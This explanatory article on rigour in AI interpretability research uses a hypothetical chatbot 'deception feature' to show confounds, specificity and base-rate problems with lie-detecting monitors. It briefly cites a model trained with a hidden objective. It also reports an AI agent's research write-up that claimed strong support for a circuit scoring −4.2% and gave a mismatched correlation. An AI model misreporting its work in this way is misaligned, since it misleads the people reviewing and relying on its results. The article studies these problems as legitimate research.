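Lee and colleagues use an imaginary translation model to show how two explanations can fit the same data. In its training examples, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could represent "doctor", which would suggest a bias, or "male", which might not. To find out which, the researcher needs sentences about women doctors or men in other jobs, because more examples of the same kind would fit both explanations.

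The dealer's lies have a similar flaw. Each one invents a detail, such as a recent repair, so the feature could represent invention rather than deception. The results so far include all four combinations of invention and deception.

| How often the feature is active | Invents a detail | Invents nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads someone | 90% (lies) | 12% (omissions) |
| Misleads nobody | 84% (stories) | 5% (honest answers) |

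The result differs far more between the two columns than between rows. "This feature responds to invented details" is therefore a better description, and it would have been hard to infer from the original 1,000 answers.

Barez and colleagues' measure of *specificity* can reveal this error, but only if the researcher thinks to test for it. The measure divides the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on all the behaviours tested. Suppose switching off the feature reduces lying by 15 percentage points, storytelling by 30 and flattery by 5. Specificity is then 15/50, or 30%. If the researcher had not tested storytelling, it would have been 15/20, or 75%.

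### How many alarms would be false

The feature might still seem useful as an alarm, since it catches 90% of the dealer's lies. But half of the original answers were lies, and deception in everyday use should be much rarer. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers contain 100 lies and 99,900 honest answers. The alarm catches 90 of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the honest answers, or 4,995. The chance that any one alarm is right is

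90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

About 98% of the alarms are false, so an alarm would be a poor reason to accuse a model of lying. The alarms could still help a developer decide which answers to check more closely, because a flagged answer is about 18 times as likely to be deceptive as an average one.

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%, and 500 honest answers are too few to establish that. Even if the feature had flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, which would mean about 600 false alarms for every 90 correct ones. The 5% figure also comes from conversations about cars, and a chatbot that writes fiction would set off the alarm much more often.

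### The framework in the 2026 survey

Barez and colleagues organise many of these checks into five dimensions, and argue that a strong method should do well on all of them.

| Dimension | What researchers check | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance a method assigns to a part matches the effect of intervening on it | Correlation between the two |
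| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for | Share of prompts on which intervening has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Whether findings survive changes that shouldn't matter | Overlap between features found with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific | Share of the behaviour lost when the parts are removed |
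| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting what the model will do |

The last dimension, whether an explanation helps people repair the model, is easy to neglect. Even a correct explanation can fail to help, so Barez and colleagues suggest comparing how many errors people fix with and without the explanation.

Their protocol has five steps:

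1. Choose the model, layers and behaviour to study, and decide in advance what counts as success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, single neurons and probes trained on labelled examples.
3. Apply the method several times with different random seeds and settings.
4. Measure the results on all five dimensions.
5. Report all five, including failures, unexplained behaviour and the comparisons with baselines.

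Barez and colleagues admit several limits. Their formulas are not the only reasonable ones, and their pass marks may have no theoretical basis. Testing everything could take too many resources in a large study, and experiments with people are slow, expensive and subjective. A method may also do well on one task, such as recalling facts, and badly on another, such as reasoning.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares eight ways of measuring faithfulness and argues that the concept leaves open some choices about how to measure it. Two careful researchers could therefore rank the same explanations differently without either making a mistake. Reporting several measures helps, provided researchers choose them before seeing which ones favour their method.

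### Calls for higher standards

The survey cites three 2026 position papers that argue for higher standards in the field. In one, Lee and colleagues want claims that an experiment could prove wrong, that other researchers can reproduce, and that predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. They rate four common families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. For example, they consider probing reproducible but answer only "maybe" on the other two.

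Orgad and colleagues would judge research partly by the decisions it makes possible. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on this theme, at least one reviewer said the work was not actionable enough. Many researchers had trouble explaining what anyone should do with their findings, even though they had chosen to submit to such a workshop.

Biderman and colleagues are more interested in theory, and want researchers to explain why a model developed a mechanism during training and to predict results before running an experiment. In one of their examples, researchers predicted that models would memorise more of the data they saw late in training. The first experiments found that the order of the data made no difference, but later ones with better methods confirmed the prediction. A failed prediction can therefore mean that the test was too weak, but repeatedly changing the test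 until it gives the predicted result doesn't provide evidence for the prediction.

The two programmes could reward different work. A steering method that beats prompting would satisfy Orgad and colleagues even if nobody knew why it worked, but Biderman and colleagues warn against this kind of success. The calls are also less independent than they look, because Fazl Barez, who led the survey, helped write all three papers. He also helped write Lan and colleagues' proposal for a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results.

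### Networks with known answers

Researchers usually can't check an explanation against the truth, because nobody knows how the model works. One way around this is to build a network whose workings are known. Tracr converts a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. The InterpBench benchmark supplies 86 partly artificial transformers with known circuits. Lan and colleagues recommend trying methods on such networks before using them on models that nobody understands.

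A method that fails on networks whose mechanisms were written by a programmer has a serious problem. Success is weaker evidence, because these networks are small and training may produce messier mechanisms than a programmer would. Other benchmarks use more natural models, but their mechanisms aren't known with the same certainty. MIB, for instance, scores how well methods find circuits and the variables they use, and keeps some of its test data private so that researchers can't tune their methods to it.

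A benchmark for the hypothetical deception feature would need a model that researchers had deliberately trained to lie. Marks and colleagues' model with a hidden objective came close to this. But lies trained into a model may be unusually easy to find, so even this test would probably make the feature look more reliable than it is.

### Whether practice has changed

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited how papers support their causal claims. They looked for *identification assumptions*, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to justify its conclusion. For example, a patching study assumes that the patch doesn't activate a pathway that is normally inactive in the model.

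None of the ten papers in the first audit had a section on these assumptions. None fully tested whether its claim could be false, though three did so partly. Five treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. Only two clearly separated the score from the causal claim, and both were mainly about flaws in existing methods.

A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no section on assumptions. But the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, where such a section could hardly appear, so this result adds little. Either 19 or 26 papers relied on a score instead of stating their assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders. Lin and Liu also picked the first ten papers by hand, all from 2023 or 2024. Their work is good evidence that well-known papers left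 important assumptions unstated, but it can't show whether this has improved since, and they didn't count how many papers used random baselines or several seeds.

Individual replications show why such counts would be useful. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other on how small networks learn group operations, a generalisation of modular addition. A third paper found that both were partly right. In another case, a researcher applied causal scrubbing to the well-known circuit for sentences about Mary and John and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers and reported them in a comment on a forum post, where few readers of the original paper would find them.

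AI agents could make replication much less work. *Mechanist* (2026) gave three AI systems the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and had them design and run their own tests. Human experts and AI judges then scored how reliable the experiments were. Those scores measure the systems' research skill, not how many of the 16 claims were true.

Research by AI agents needs checking too. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that reruns the code behind research reports, including some written by agents. One agent's report concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2%. Another report gave a key correlation as 0.66, but the system got 0.72 each time it reran the work. A reviewer who read only the text could have missed that discrepancy.

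### Whether strict standards would stifle exploration

Some researchers worry that formal standards would discourage unusual ideas or set the rules before anyone knows which methods are good. David Bau, an interpretability researcher whom Orgad and colleagues cite, defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can tell in advance which techniques will be useful. The history of fact editing supports him. A 2021 study that described MLP layers as a kind of memory recommended no particular use, but it helped inspire later methods for changing what a model recalls.

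Lan and colleagues reply that standards can be few, justified by evidence and open to revision. They don't expect new techniques to quickly make these standards obsolete, because general methods such as activation patching and steering have lasted. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is necessary and don't ask every project to have an immediate use.

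Lin and Liu's answer is the most practical, because the evidence they require depends on the claim. Their rules apply only to papers that claim to have found a cause, so researchers can still publish an early observation if they describe it as one. The invented researcher could have reported on the first day that a feature was often active when a model lied about cars. The other tests become necessary when the researcher calls the feature a deception detector, or when a developer wants to rely on it.
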